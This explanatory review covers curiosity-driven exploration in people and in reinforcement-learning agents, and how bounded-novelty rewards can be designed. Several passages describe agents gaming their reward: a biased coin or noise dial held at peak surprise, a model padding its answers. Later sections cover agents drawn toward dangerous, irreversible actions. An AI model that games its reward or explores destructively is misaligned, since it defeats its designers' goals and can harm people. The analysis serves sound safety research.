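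However, the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups, and individual weights varied so widely that many must have been negative, meaning that those people tended to leave games in which they were improving. So the experiment shows that progress influences people's choices, but not that most people seek it. It also can't show that following progress made people learn more, since fast learners have more progress to follow. The measure of progress is also noisy. If the 15 rounds are split into seven and eight, luck alone typically produces a change of about 26 percentage points in the random game.

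Later experiments suggest that people respond to novelty as well as progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making progress there, and when they moved on, they favoured places that looked new and where they could expect to learn. Their 2024 paper, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, reported similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds who were guessing where characters would hide.

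We don't yet know which measure of progress people use. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be suboptimal and that its sign should be ignored. If the rules of a game change, for example, a player's errors rise and ordinary progress turns negative just when there is something new to learn. But ignoring the sign would also make lucky and unlucky streaks in the random game look like progress. With a 15-round measure, this apparent progress would average about 20 points. Chartouny and colleagues say new experiments are needed to tell the versions apart.

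### Difficulty and fun in video games

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) looked for the inverted U in people's play outside the laboratory. They analysed about 1.8 million votes on more than 260,000 player-built levels from three games: Robozzle, a programming puzzle, Trackmania, a racing game, and Super Mario Maker, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. In all three, players preferred levels of medium difficulty to the hardest ones, and the ratings fitted an inverted U.

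None of these data show how much anyone learned, and the measures differ in quality. In Robozzle, the difficulty scores came from the players, who might call a level "medium" because they enjoyed it. In Trackmania, enjoyment was measured by the total number of awards, so a level could score highly because more people had tried it. Super Mario Maker has the best measure of difficulty, the share of players who tried a level and failed. Its players also liked the easiest levels, and preferred levels that were about as hard as the creator's label suggested.

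Brändle and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they could simulate learning progress. In one, 98 people guessed the next number each of a series of machines would give, and could move on to the next machine whenever they liked. Some machines gave almost the same number each time, while others were close to random. The simulated learner initially assumed a variance of 10 and kept learning longest from machines with a variance of 10 or 100, but people stayed longest with machines whose variance was 1.

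In the other experiment, 44 people uncovered numbers on grids where neighbouring numbers could be similar or unrelated. Again, the grids people stayed with longest were smoother and more predictable than those on which the simulated learner kept improving longest. People also stayed longer when the numbers were high, even though the points were worth nothing.

Both experiments produced an inverted U, but both peaks were at easier settings than the simulation suggested. The researchers can explain this in the guessing game by assuming that people expected less noise, which moves the simulated peak. That is plausible, but they did not measure people's expectations beforehand. A more direct test comes from an earlier study that Brändle and colleagues describe. Researchers adjusted a game so that players could not make progress, and found no link between enjoyment and how well the difficulty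 matched the player's skill.

### Making sense of a painting

A painting has no success rate, but viewers can become less puzzled by it, and art theorists have long argued that the pleasure comes from this change. Duan, Hou and colleagues tested the idea in *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* (2026), using data from three studies and 1,127 people without art training.

In the first study, 519 people rated eight paintings before and after one of four activities: writing their own interpretation of each painting, reading an expert's, seeing the painting flash up nine times, or writing about an unrelated topic while looking at it. Writing an interpretation lowered uncertainty by 0.67 points more on a seven-point scale than writing about an unrelated topic did, and raised liking by 0.89 points more. It also raised liking by 0.51 points more than reading the expert's interpretation did.

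It is less clear why liking rose. For paintings that were easy to understand, writing an interpretation did not reduce uncertainty significantly more than the other activities, yet the extra liking was about the same as for puzzling paintings. If resolving uncertainty caused the extra liking, the increase should have been smaller for paintings that left little to resolve. Duan and colleagues found that the drop in uncertainty explained only part of the rise in beauty ratings. The effort of writing, or a feeling of having contributed something, could explain the rest.

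In the second study, guessing the artist's intention raised liking more for moderately uncertain paintings, while personal associations did so more for the most uncertain ones. A learner can therefore make progress on material that seems too difficult by asking a different question about it, which a curve based only on the material's difficulty would not show.

### Fifty pictures in random order

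Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy television for people. Their 57 participants moved among 61 images by clicking one of three discs under each. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and everyone had to reach a goal five times. To get to the goals, participants had to pass through a chain of six images. At the fourth, one disc took them out of the chain and into a set of 50 other images. At each image in this set, two discs took them to another of the 50 at random, and the third always took them back to the chain.

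Everyone reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the other two was about one in a hundred million. The researchers had randomly assigned its value for each person, so some people had already found the best prize and others knew there were better ones. People who had found only 2 francs searched longest afterwards and spent the most time among the random images. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found 4 francs also kept going back, although they had nothing more to gain.

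It was reasonable for the 2-franc group to keep looking, as Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge, but they kept looking in a part of the environment they should have learned from experience was random. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the reason, since 30 of the 57 could draw the whole chain afterwards.

The researchers fitted reinforcement learning models to people's clicks, with surprise, information gain or novelty as the intrinsic reward. They defined novelty as

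novelty = −log₂ (share of all visits that went to this image)

if expressed in bits. Suppose someone has made 400 moves, half of them among the 50 random images and half among the eight others that are not goals. Each random image has had 4 visits and a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the others has had 25 visits and a novelty of 4 bits. After 4,000 moves divided in the same way, these values are unchanged, because only the share of visits matters. A count bonus of 1/√N would have fallen by about two thirds. Information gain would have fallen too, as the person learned where each click could lead.

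The novelty model described most people's behaviour best, followed by the information gain model. By the fifth round, the novelty model correctly predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. But the models with intrinsic rewards had 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard them as summaries of behaviour rather than theories of how people think.

The researchers also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, which they saw as a sign of inattention. Three were in the 4-franc group and none were in the 2-franc group. Excluding them may have made the effect of hoping for a better prize look larger than it was, and made the random images look less attractive to people with nothing to gain.

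These results don't mean that people would watch static, because the random images were 50 different pictures that people called up themselves. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to scrolling through social media. Monkeys seem to avoid pure noise when they have a better option. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques two buttons that made a puppet pop up on a screen, with no other reward. The animals' choices shifted towards the button that put the puppet in moderately unpredictable positions, by 9.6 percentage points when the other button's puppet positions were nearly fixed and by 13.5 when they were random. But these results come from only eight and five animals, respectively.

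An earlier experiment shows why seeking novelty might be sensible. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had 12 people search for a goal among ten other images, with no random part. Wrong clicks often sent people back to the start, so they had seen the images near the goal least, and seeking novelty led them towards it. They found the goal after 118 clicks on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. Novelty again explained their search better than surprise or uncertainty did.

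Seeking novelty can also cost people money. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that paid off half the time. They chose a new option instead in more than 40% of trials, even though experience suggested that it would pay off only 20% of the time.

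### Which part of human curiosity to copy

*Causality in the human niche* (2025), which draws lessons from human thinking for machine learning, argues that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself. The experiments above support this only in part. Learning progress affects what people do, but so do novelty, success, expectations and the hope of a better prize. So we can't conclude that a machine rewarded for learning progress explores as people do, or that copying people would protect it from noise.

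Copying whatever accompanies successful human exploration is also risky. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. People who achieved more in the game had also visited a greater variety of states (entropy) and had more control over what happened next (empowerment). Information gain was not reliably associated with success. The researchers suggest that entropy and empowerment may be better guides for designing rewards.

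Part of this correlation arises because Lidayan and colleagues included what the player was carrying in their definition of a state. Anyone who collects wood and makes a pickaxe therefore visits new states, so achievement automatically raises entropy. They also measured information gain by counting how often people had tried each action in each state, and that count rises even when the action does nothing. An agent trained with a reward based on entropy ended up with less entropy than one trained with a reward for novelty, so rewarding a quantity that is high in good explorers won't necessarily produce good exploration.

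Ten and colleagues suggest that frustration may eventually make people give up on an unsolvable problem, and that boredom pushes them away from tasks that are too easy or too hard. An agent trained for millions of steps on one intrinsic reward has neither of these limits unless its designer adds them.

Designers could instead copy the people who explored best. In the monster games, players guided by their progress mastered more than players drawn to whatever they were getting wrong. The progress-guided players are a better model for a machine than the average participant because their strategy seems to work, whether or not it is typical of people.

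## Can a reward be built that pays only for moderate novelty?

The evidence that people prefer moderate novelty is mixed, but a designer can give a machine that preference with a bounded-novelty objective, in which the reward levels off or falls once novelty passes a set level. Researchers have built such objectives since at least 2001, at first for programs that draw.

### A reward minus a punishment

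Rob Saunders and John Gero's program in *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) searches the patterns that a simulated Spirograph, a drawing toy with geared wheels, can produce. Wu explains how it decides what is interesting. The program keeps a map of the kinds of pattern it has seen often, and a new pattern counts as more novel the less it resembles them. The program then turns novelty, N, into interest:

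interest = R / (1 + e^(−a(N − r))) − P / (1 + e^(−b(N − p)))

The first term is a reward and the second is a punishment. Each is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to a maximum. R and P are the two maxima, a and b set how steeply the curves rise, and r and p are the novelty levels at which they reach half their maxima. The formula uses smooth curves to express Berlyne's subtraction of aversion from reward.

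Wu gives no values for the six settings. With invented ones (R = 1, P = 2, a = b = 10, r = 0.3 and p = 0.7), the formula gives:

| Novelty | Reward | Punishment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.46 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.91 | −0.91 |

Interest peaks at about 0.67, when novelty is near 0.45. It becomes negative at high novelty because the maximum punishment is twice the maximum reward. If the two were equal, interest would fall almost to zero, and the program would ignore very strange patterns instead of avoiding them.

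Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher later used the same curve as an intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning, for computer-controlled game characters and for robots whose parts can be rearranged. In the version for game characters, an event's novelty also fades each time it recurs. Each new interesting event disturbs the character's habits and makes its behaviour more varied.

The six settings are hard to choose by hand. *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos* (2019) fits them to a small set of examples to predict how persuasive people will find an image. Even a fitted curve needs a measure of novelty for its horizontal axis, and the same item could be far too novel or not novel enough, depending on the measure. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4)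 and (3, 9). A new point at (10, 100) is about 91 units from its nearest neighbour, so it is extremely novel by distance. But it lies exactly on the curve y = x², so an observer who has worked out the rule finds nothing novel in it.

The falling side of the curve can also discourage an agent from exploring. Suppose a new room has a novelty of 0.8. The agent receives −0.47 on entering and learns to stay away, so the room never becomes familiar enough to be interesting. The agent can reach it only if less novel places nearby gradually make it look more familiar. A reward that levels off instead of falling would avoid this, but it would also keep rewarding static.

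### Paintings that fit no style

In *CAN* (2017), Elgammal, Liu and colleagues wanted a program to make art that is "novel, but not too novel". They started from a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces images from random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from a collection of real images. When this works, the generator produces images much like those in the collection, so the training doesn't reward it for inventing anything.

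The researchers' version, the Creative Adversarial Network, trained on 75,753 paintings with labels for 25 styles, such as Baroque and Cubism. Its discriminator learns both to recognise real art and to name the style. The generator therefore gets two signals. It does better when the discriminator accepts an image as art, and worse when the discriminator can tell which style the image belongs to. The penalty for a recognisable style is

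style penalty = −Σ [(1/K) × log c + (1 − 1/K) × log(1 − c)]

where K is the number of styles, c is the probability that the discriminator gives to a style, and the sum runs over all styles. The penalty is smallest when every style is equally likely. With only two styles, it would be 1.39 for an even split and 4.62 for a split of 99% to 1%, and it grows without limit as the discriminator approaches certainty. Elgammal and colleagues chose this formula over ordinary entropy because entropy only falls to zero at that point, which would give the generator a weaker push away from established styles.

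Only the requirement that the image pass as art can keep the ambiguity moderate, because the style penalty doesn't favour a moderate amount. That requirement should discourage the generator from making images too unlike the paintings in the collection.

In two experiments, people judged whether an artist or a computer had made each image and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5. The comparison images came from a standard adversarial network and two sets of 25 works by artists, one by Abstract Expressionists and the other from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The second experiment used a sharper version of the standard network, and people answered questions about each image's novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity before judging who had made it.

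| Images | Judged to be by an artist, first experiment | Liking, first experiment | Judged to be by an artist, second experiment | Liking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 3.2 | 75% | 3.30 |
| Standard network | 35% | 2.8 | 65% | 3.23 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 3.3 | 85% | 3.38 |
| Art Basel | 41% | 2.8 | 48% | 2.95 |

People liked the new network's images only slightly more than the standard network's when both sets were equally sharp. They took the new network's images for human work more often than they did the paintings from Art Basel, but the researchers had left out Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have shown that a person made them. The researchers also ask whether viewers simply preferred older styles, which would suggest that the network's images were not very creative.

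A third experiment had 21 people rate how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring the images seemed. The network's images scored higher than the artists' on all four, for example 3.3 against 2.7 for intention. The researchers had predicted that the artists' images would score higher.

The last experiment was the best test of the style penalty. It compared the network with a version that learned about styles but had no penalty for using them. Art history students who saw one image from each, side by side, chose the image from the network with the penalty as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. So the penalty seems to have raised novelty modestly without making the images less attractive. But the researchers didn't vary the penalty's strength, so the experiment can't show whether a moderate amount of ambiguity works better than a large one.

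### Lowering surprise, or choosing a direction

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the usual curiosity reward upside down. Their agent keeps a running model of the situations it has met in the current episode and receives

reward = log(probability of the new situation under that model)

which is highest for familiar situations. The researchers argue that the real world provides plenty of novelty without any help from the agent, through weather, accidents and other agents, so keeping things orderly takes skill.

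In the block-stacking game Tetris, new pieces pile up unless the player clears them. An agent trained to minimise surprise, with no reward from the game, learned to play almost perfectly and did as well as an agent rewarded for surviving. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied heaps and played worse over time. The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Figures rewarded for novelty jumped off, because they could fall in many different ways.

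The method works only in a world that becomes disorderly by itself. In a quiet maze, an agent can minimise surprise by standing still, which is known as the dark room problem. Berseth and colleagues expected their agent to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason. It also explored too little in some of their own tasks. In one, a haunted house, the agent had to find a door to a room that its pursuers couldn't enter, and it succeeded only with an added bonus for visiting new places. This bonus can work with the reward for familiarity because the agent may have to accept some surprise now to avoid more later.

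Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide which way to go. Before each episode, it chooses whether to earn its reward for raising surprise or for lowering it. Afterwards, it scores the choice by how far the entropy of the situations it met differed from that of an agent acting at random:

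score = |entropy of the episode − entropy under random actions| / entropy under random actions

For example, random actions might give an entropy of 50 bits, which the agent can raise to 60 or lower to 20. The scores are then 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent learns to lower surprise. The idea is that a large difference in either direction shows control over the environment.

In several games, the agent learned whether raising or lowering surprise was more useful. It raised surprise in a maze, where it had to move around to reach the goal, and lowered it in Tetris. It also lowered surprise on a large field of randomly moving butterflies by catching more than half of them, since a caught butterfly no longer moves. It did about as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward in simplified versions of Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, and Breakout.

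But games don't always reward control over surprise. The method helped little in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, where agents acting at random and agents trained on the score met similar levels of entropy. It could also push the agent in the wrong direction. When butterflies were so densely packed that random movement caught most of them, the agent avoided them because that changed the entropy more. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between catching and avoiding them.

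Neither method rewards moderate surprise. The surprise-minimising agent seeks as little surprise as possible, and the adaptive agent seeks whichever extreme it can move further towards. A television the agent can switch on would probably count as something it controls, since watching it all day would raise entropy far above the level that random actions produce.

### Text with a set level of surprise

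Researchers studying how language models choose words came closer to finding a moderate level of surprise that a reward could target. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the probability a model gave to a sentence with people's ratings of it. Ratings generally rose with probability, but only up to a point, and the most probable sentences were unexpectedly bad. The ratings therefore form an inverted U when plotted against surprise, with the peak nearer the predictable end.

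*Mirostat* (2020) describes a way to hold text at a chosen level. The designer sets a target, such as 3 bits per word. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It estimates how many of the model's most likely words to consider, so that the surprise should come out close to the target.
2. It picks one of those words at random, according to the model's probabilities.
3. It subtracts the target from the word's actual surprise. If the word carried 5 bits, the error is 2 bits.
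4. It uses the error to adjust the limit for the next word, considering fewer words after too much surprise and more after too little.

The target is the same for every word, although some positions in a sentence allow many good words and others only one. Clara Meister and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with locally typical sampling, which sets the target for each word at the entropy of the model's forecast. Suppose the model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. The second word is closest to that, so the program adds it to the list of candidates first and the most likely word next, stopping once the candidates' total probability reaches a threshold. With a low enough threshold, it would leave out the most likely word.

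These methods are now several years old. Min-p sampling, which appeared in 2024, keeps every word that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one, with no target for surprise. Work on exploration has moved the control into training, as with Shen's floor and ceiling for entropy and the capped bonus of Dai and colleagues. The change matters because a model can learn to exploit a reward it trains on, but not a target that a sampler applies after training is finished.

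### A coin at the peak

A biased coin shows how an agent could exploit such a target. Let s be the average surprise, in bits, that an agent expects from its next observation, and suppose the designer wants about half a bit:

reward = 4 × s × (1 − s)

This equals 1 at half a bit and falls to zero at 0 and 1 bit. For coins whose bias the agent already knows, it gives:

| Chance of heads | Average surprise (bits) | Reward per toss |
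|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent no longer gets any reward for tossing a fair coin, which fixes the original example. But a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has an entropy of almost exactly half a bit, where the reward is highest, so the agent can keep tossing it forever and get the maximum reward each time without learning anything.

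Learning does worse under this reward. In the corridor, an ideal learner expects 1 bit of surprise on its first walk and none afterwards, so it earns nothing. A slower learner, whose expected surprise starts at 1 bit and falls by a tenth with every walk, earns about 19 points in total as it passes through the middle of the scale. The biased coin earns as much in 19 tosses. As an agent learns something, its expected surprise must eventually fall below the peak, whereas a source of noise can keep it there. A reward for moderate surprise can therefore favour noise over knowledge even more than an ordinary surprise reward does.

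An agent that can adjust a source of noise can turn it up when the reward rises and down when it falls until the reward peaks, so it doesn't need to find the right coin by luck. This is an easy problem for reinforcement learning. If the reward uses an average over several steps, even a fair coin works, because an agent that tosses it every second step averages half a bit of surprise per step.

Measuring each observation separately doesn't solve this either. If the reward peaks at 5 bits, a remote control that brings up one of 32 equally likely pictures gives the agent the maximum reward at every press, because each picture carries 5 bits. Saunders and Gero's curve has a similar weakness, although it uses resemblance instead of probability. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, halving the contrast of the static would halve the static's distance from the best guess, so an agent with a contrast control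 could put static anywhere on the curve.

A reward that levels off at a cap has a milder fault. It limits what an agent can earn from noise, but above the cap the agent earns the same from noise, from learning a little and from learning a lot. Suppose the agent that could earn 3 points a step from a television, or 10 points a step from a maze, falling to zero over 1,000 steps, with a 100-point exit at the end, now has its curiosity reward capped at 1 point a step, while the exit stays at 100. If the agent knows about the exit, it finishes the maze, because the last 100 steps earn 50 points plus the exit, against 100 points from the television. Without the cap, the exit would need to be worth more than 450 points for the agent to finish. But an agent that has not yet found the exit earns 1 point a step from either activity for the first 900 steps, so it has no reason to start on the maze.

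### What a sound objective would need

These failures suggest four requirements. The list is an inference from the examples, not an established standard or a tested design.

1. The reward should measure something reducible, judged against a learner that keeps what it learns.
2. The total reward for novelty should have a ceiling.
3. A separate test should check quality or relevance, and novelty that fails it should earn nothing.
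4. The agent should not be able to set the measure for itself.

The first requirement comes from the biased coin, which a reward for information gain would ignore once the agent knew the bias. The learner also has to update, or it will earn the same reward twice, as *AutoDiscovery* did when it reworded old hypotheses. A reward that meets this requirement may not need a curve that favors moderate novelty, because learning itself can produce that preference. Wu counts information gain and improvement in prediction among the methods that avoid both boring and overwhelming situations.

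A ceiling is still useful because some reducible quantities can grow without limit, as compression progress does for an agent with an encryption device. The ceiling has to apply to the total reward, since a limit on each step can distort what the agent learns. In the earlier example, a machine reveals either four coins at once or three coins one at a time. If each step can earn at most 1 bit, the agent earns 1 bit for learning all four coins and 3 bits for learning three, so it chooses to learn less. With a ceiling of 4 bits or more on the total, learning all four coins remains the better choice. A ceiling on the total also lets the designer set the reward for the task higher than all the curiosity reward the agent could ever earn, which a per-step limit cannot guarantee over a long run.

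The third requirement concerns what the agent is curious about, since even limited curiosity can be wasted. Canaan and colleagues point out that a program that prints random characters would score highly for novelty, though nobody would call the results poems. They also imagine a space probe searching for ore that finds little in a region it expected to be rich and plenty in one it expected to be poor. It may learn equally much about where ore lies from each discovery, but only the second leads it directly to ore.

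Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a simple form of such a test in their work on evolving robot controllers. Their original method, novelty search, selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of their nearest neighbours among current and earlier candidates. It uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Canaan and colleagues report that this can beat a direct search for the goal when apparent progress leads to dead ends. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley added a minimal criterion, such as staying upright for a walking robot. Candidates that fail it get no credit for novelty, and the rest compete on novelty alone. In their maze experiments, the new version found solutions more consistently than novelty search did. However, the search has no guidance until some candidate passes, so it needs a suitable starting point.

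The test also has to cover everything the novelty score covers. In Chen and colleagues' maths problems, the test covered only the final answer, and the model padded its responses. A minimal criterion that checked only the final answer would not have stopped the padding.

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. An agent with a noise dial can set its own surprise, and one with an encryption device can set its own learning progress. One remedy is to measure improvement on observations that somebody else collects, and another is to make the agent's gain depend on an opponent. Wu describes a system Schmidhuber proposed in the late 1990s, in which two modules bet on the results of computations. When they disagree, the one that is right takes the other's stake. Each tries to draw the other into computations that will surprise it, but the loser learns from its mistake, so the same trick soon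 stops working. Bets on a fair coin would earn neither module a profit on average. The two modules could still spend their time on puzzles of no use to anyone else, so the system would also need a test of relevance.

### Which designs come closest

The table compares some existing designs with the four requirements. The judgements are based on how each method works, and none of the researchers set out to meet this list.

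| Design | Reducible, with a learner that updates | Ceiling on the total | Separate quality test | Agent cannot set the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and Gero's curve | No | No, only on each pattern | No | No |
| Creative Adversarial Network | No | No, only on each image | Yes | Partly |
| Surprise-adaptive agent | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal-criterion novelty search | No | No | Yes | Partly |
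| Capped bonus of Dai and colleagues | No | No, only on each answer | Partly | No |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Yes, approximately | No | No | No |
| Exact information gain over a fixed list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *OMNI* | Yes | No, only on each task | Yes | Mostly |

Saunders and Gero's program updates its map, so a pattern becomes less novel as it recurs, but fresh noise can remain novel. The Creative Adversarial Network's discriminator learns styles only from existing paintings, so an image that fits none of them can keep its high style score however often the generator produces something similar. The art test limits this repetition slightly, since the discriminator may learn to recognise a repeated image as a fake. Training the discriminator on real paintings only partly limits the generator's control over the measure, because the generator is trained to fool the discriminator.

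In minimal-criterion novelty search, the designer fixes the criterion, but candidates can still score highly for differences that don't matter. The capped bonus only partly tests for quality, because wrong answers can still earn it.

Exact information gain meets three of the four requirements as long as the list of hypotheses stays fixed. But it doesn't account for relevance, and computing it is rarely feasible.

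*OMNI* is the closest practical design. It uses the language model's judgements to choose training tasks, not to reward the agent, so the agent has no incentive to influence those judgements. A task generator trained to get favourable judgements would have that incentive. The agent's success rate on a task can't exceed 100%, which limits its progress on each one, but there is no limit on the number of tasks.

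A combined objective might look like this:

reward = pass × min(improvement on outside observations, remaining allowance)

"Pass" is 1 if the result meets the quality test and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody other than the agent supplies the outside observations, and the allowance shrinks with every reward. Tossing a coin whose bias is already known would earn nothing, because more tosses wouldn't improve any predictions. Learning an old encryption key would also earn nothing, unless the outside observations used the same key. Learning the bend in the corridor would earn a reward once, if those observations included the corridor.

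That last condition shows that the fourth requirement conflicts with the purpose of exploring. A designer who wants a map of an unknown building has no pictures of its far rooms to test the agent on, so the agent would earn nothing for learning the layout of a far room it discovers. A second agent could collect the missing observations by following the first, but the first would then again influence what it is tested on, by choosing where to lead. The designer could accept some of that influence and restrict the agent to places where it can't generate its own data, such as a building without televisions or computers. But an agent that can write and run programs would lose much of its usefulness under that restriction.

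## Does limiting novelty make exploration safe?

The objective at the end of the last section would stop an agent from earning reward by tossing coins or unlocking its own puzzles. The agent could still do harm while it learned, like the one that opened every valve in a chemical plant to find out what each did.

Suppose the agent's reward follows Saunders and Gero's curve, with the earlier settings. The agent has opened eleven valves without incident. The twelfth looks much like the others, so its novelty is only 0.4 and the agent earns 0.64 for opening it. The valve releases a toxic gas, which proves fatal. The control room has a screensaver unlike anything the agent has seen. Its novelty is 0.8, so the agent would lose 0.47 for looking at it. The bounded reward therefore encourages the agent to open the deadly valve, while discouraging it from looking at a harmless screensaver. A stricter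 bound would not fix this, because the next valve might look even more familiar and be even more dangerous.

Novelty measures how much an observation differs from the agent's own record, not whether people or equipment get harmed. Limiting novelty can still prevent harm, for example by keeping a robot within ten metres of its usual route when everything in that area is safe, but the designer has to know beforehand that the area is safe.

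### Lingering near deadly objects

Some evidence suggests that rewards for novelty draw agents towards danger. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used their copying-error bonus to train an agent to play the game Montezuma's Revenge. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high.

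This is an informal observation, with no count of how often it happened, but a plot of the bonus over one episode is consistent with it. Of the spikes the researchers numbered, four came when the agent lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. The bonus also spiked when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. The bonus rewarded rare events in general, and many rare events in this game are dangerous.

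The researchers had also deliberately reduced the penalty for dying. In most training, "game over" ends the episode and cuts off all later reward, but they let the novelty reward continue across episodes, so dying only meant starting again. Agents trained on novelty alone found more rooms this way. Suppose an agent can safely collect 30 more points of novelty, or first attempt a jump that succeeds half the time and leads to a secret room worth another 20. If death ends everything, jumping is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 points on average, less than the 30 available without it, so the agent doesn't jump. If death only sends the agent back to the start, with the 30 points still to collect, jumping is worth 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, so it jumps.

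Burda and colleagues argue that counting future novelty rewards past a game over is closer to how people explore games, where the main penalty for dying is having to replay the beginning. That makes sense in a simulator, but a physical plant can't be reset. For the game's own points, they kept the usual rule of stopping the count at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

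### Curiosity and control among lava

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted how often curious agents died. Their grid contains walls, lava that ends the episode, and ice on which the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner and must get through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a shortcut over ice or by a longer but reliable route.

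The researchers compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment, which measures control over future observations. They also tried the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Each agent had five runs of 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into lava while trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

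An agent can learn what happens on ordinary floor in a single visit, but it needs many visits to estimate the odds of each outcome on ice. The ice would stop producing reward for an ideal learner once it knew those odds, but until then it keeps producing reward for longer than ordinary floor does, which may explain some of the deaths. The benefit of combining the rewards was less pronounced in a test, over a million steps, with an agent that learned its own representation of the grid from images.

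A ratio of discoveries to deaths is a reasonable score if the agent can restart, but not if a single death is unacceptable. Empowerment also protects only the agent's own ability to act. It steers the agent away from lava because the agent can do nothing once it has fallen in. It doesn't steer the agent away from harming others, because a lever that reliably injures somebody else gives the agent as much control as one that switches on a lamp.

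### Why trying everything ends in destruction

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption.

Their theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any world whose probabilities a program could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds, since an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever. The argument then runs as follows:

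1. Suppose a lever keeps coming within the agent's reach, but the agent pulls it five times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that a sixth pull brings maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never makes a sixth pull, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds.
4. In the second world, it therefore misses the maximal rewards forever, which means that it is not asymptotically optimal.
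5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pulling the lever. The same reasoning applies to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
6. Suppose one such sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent then has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Over endless attempts, the chance of survival is zero.

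The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring situation gives the agent a real chance of it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself, though they accept that the term does not suit a chess program. The proof also covers any other event that would appear in the agent's record, so an explosion that kills bystanders would likewise either happen or become inaccessible.

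The theorem doesn't predict when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't cover agents that stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons, one that always pays half a point and one that pays nothing at first but may start paying a full point at some unknown time. An agent that maximises its expected reward has good reason to try the second button early on. If that button still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay is about 1%, which is too low to justify giving up the certain half point to keep trying it. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, a question he never settled because he never tried.

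A ceiling on the total reward for novelty could also make an agent stop exploring, so that the theorem no longer applies to it. But the agent might not stop soon enough. If it opens each of twelve valves once and then stops, it has explored very little by the theorem's standard but has still released the gas.

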